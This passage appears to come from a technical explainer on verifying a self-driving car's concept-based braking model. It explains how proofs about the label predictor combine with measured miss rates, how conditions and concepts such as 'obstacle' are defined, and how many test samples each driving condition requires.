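A measurement connects the two. Suppose testers photograph 1,000 randomly chosen obstacles on city streets in daylight, and 970 of them score above 0.9. Together with the theorem, this supports the claim that the car brakes for about 97 percent of obstacles in those conditions, or at least 96 percent allowing for sampling error. The car may do better, since it also brakes for some obstacles with lower scores.

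Instead of proving anything, testers could count how often the car brakes for the 1,000 obstacles. For this small rule, the proof adds little to that test. A proof is more useful when the label predictor has many inputs, because it covers combinations that never came up in testing. It also lets engineers reuse measurements. If they change the braking rule, they can prove the new version in seconds and keep the old perception data. If they retrain the encoder, the theorem about the label predictor still holds, but they have to measure the miss rate again.

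Because the claim is limited to daylight, the car must detect whether it is daylight before relying on it. If a neural network does this, its error rate matters too. The chain of checks can end with a person or with an instrument whose errors engineers understand better, such as a light sensor, but not with another variable whose accuracy nobody has checked. "Obstacle" also needs a definition that people can apply consistently, for instance to a plastic bag blowing across the road, because otherwise there is no correct answer to compare the variable with.

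### Evidence for each premise

| Premise | Evidence that supports it | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Miss rates on labeled images for each condition, including images that separate the concept from likely proxies | Average concept accuracy, or correct final answers |
| Dependence | Rounded scores with no other inputs, or a proof that covers every score and every side-channel value | Low leakage scores, or a list of the largest weights |
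| Correction | Results for each image after full and partial corrections, especially where the encoder was wrong, or a proof that covers the inserted values | Better average accuracy after correcting every concept |

The dependence premise is the easiest to establish because it concerns only the label predictor, which is usually small enough for a solver to check completely. The correction premise is harder to establish in models with side channels or concept vectors, because a correction leaves some image-dependent information in place. A proof would have to cover every value this information can take. Without one, testers can only sample those values.

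Accuracy can only come from data, and the amount needed grows quickly with the number of conditions. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate in fog is below 1 percent, testers need about 300 independent foggy obstacles with no misses. A hundred video frames of the same van count as roughly one obstacle. If the conditions are fog, darkness, rain, glare and high speed, each present or absent, there are 32 combinations, and meeting the same standard in each takes about 9,600 obstacles in total. Some combinations, such as glare with thick fog, may be too rare to collect, and engineers would have to exclude them from the stated conditions and make sure the car can recognize them.
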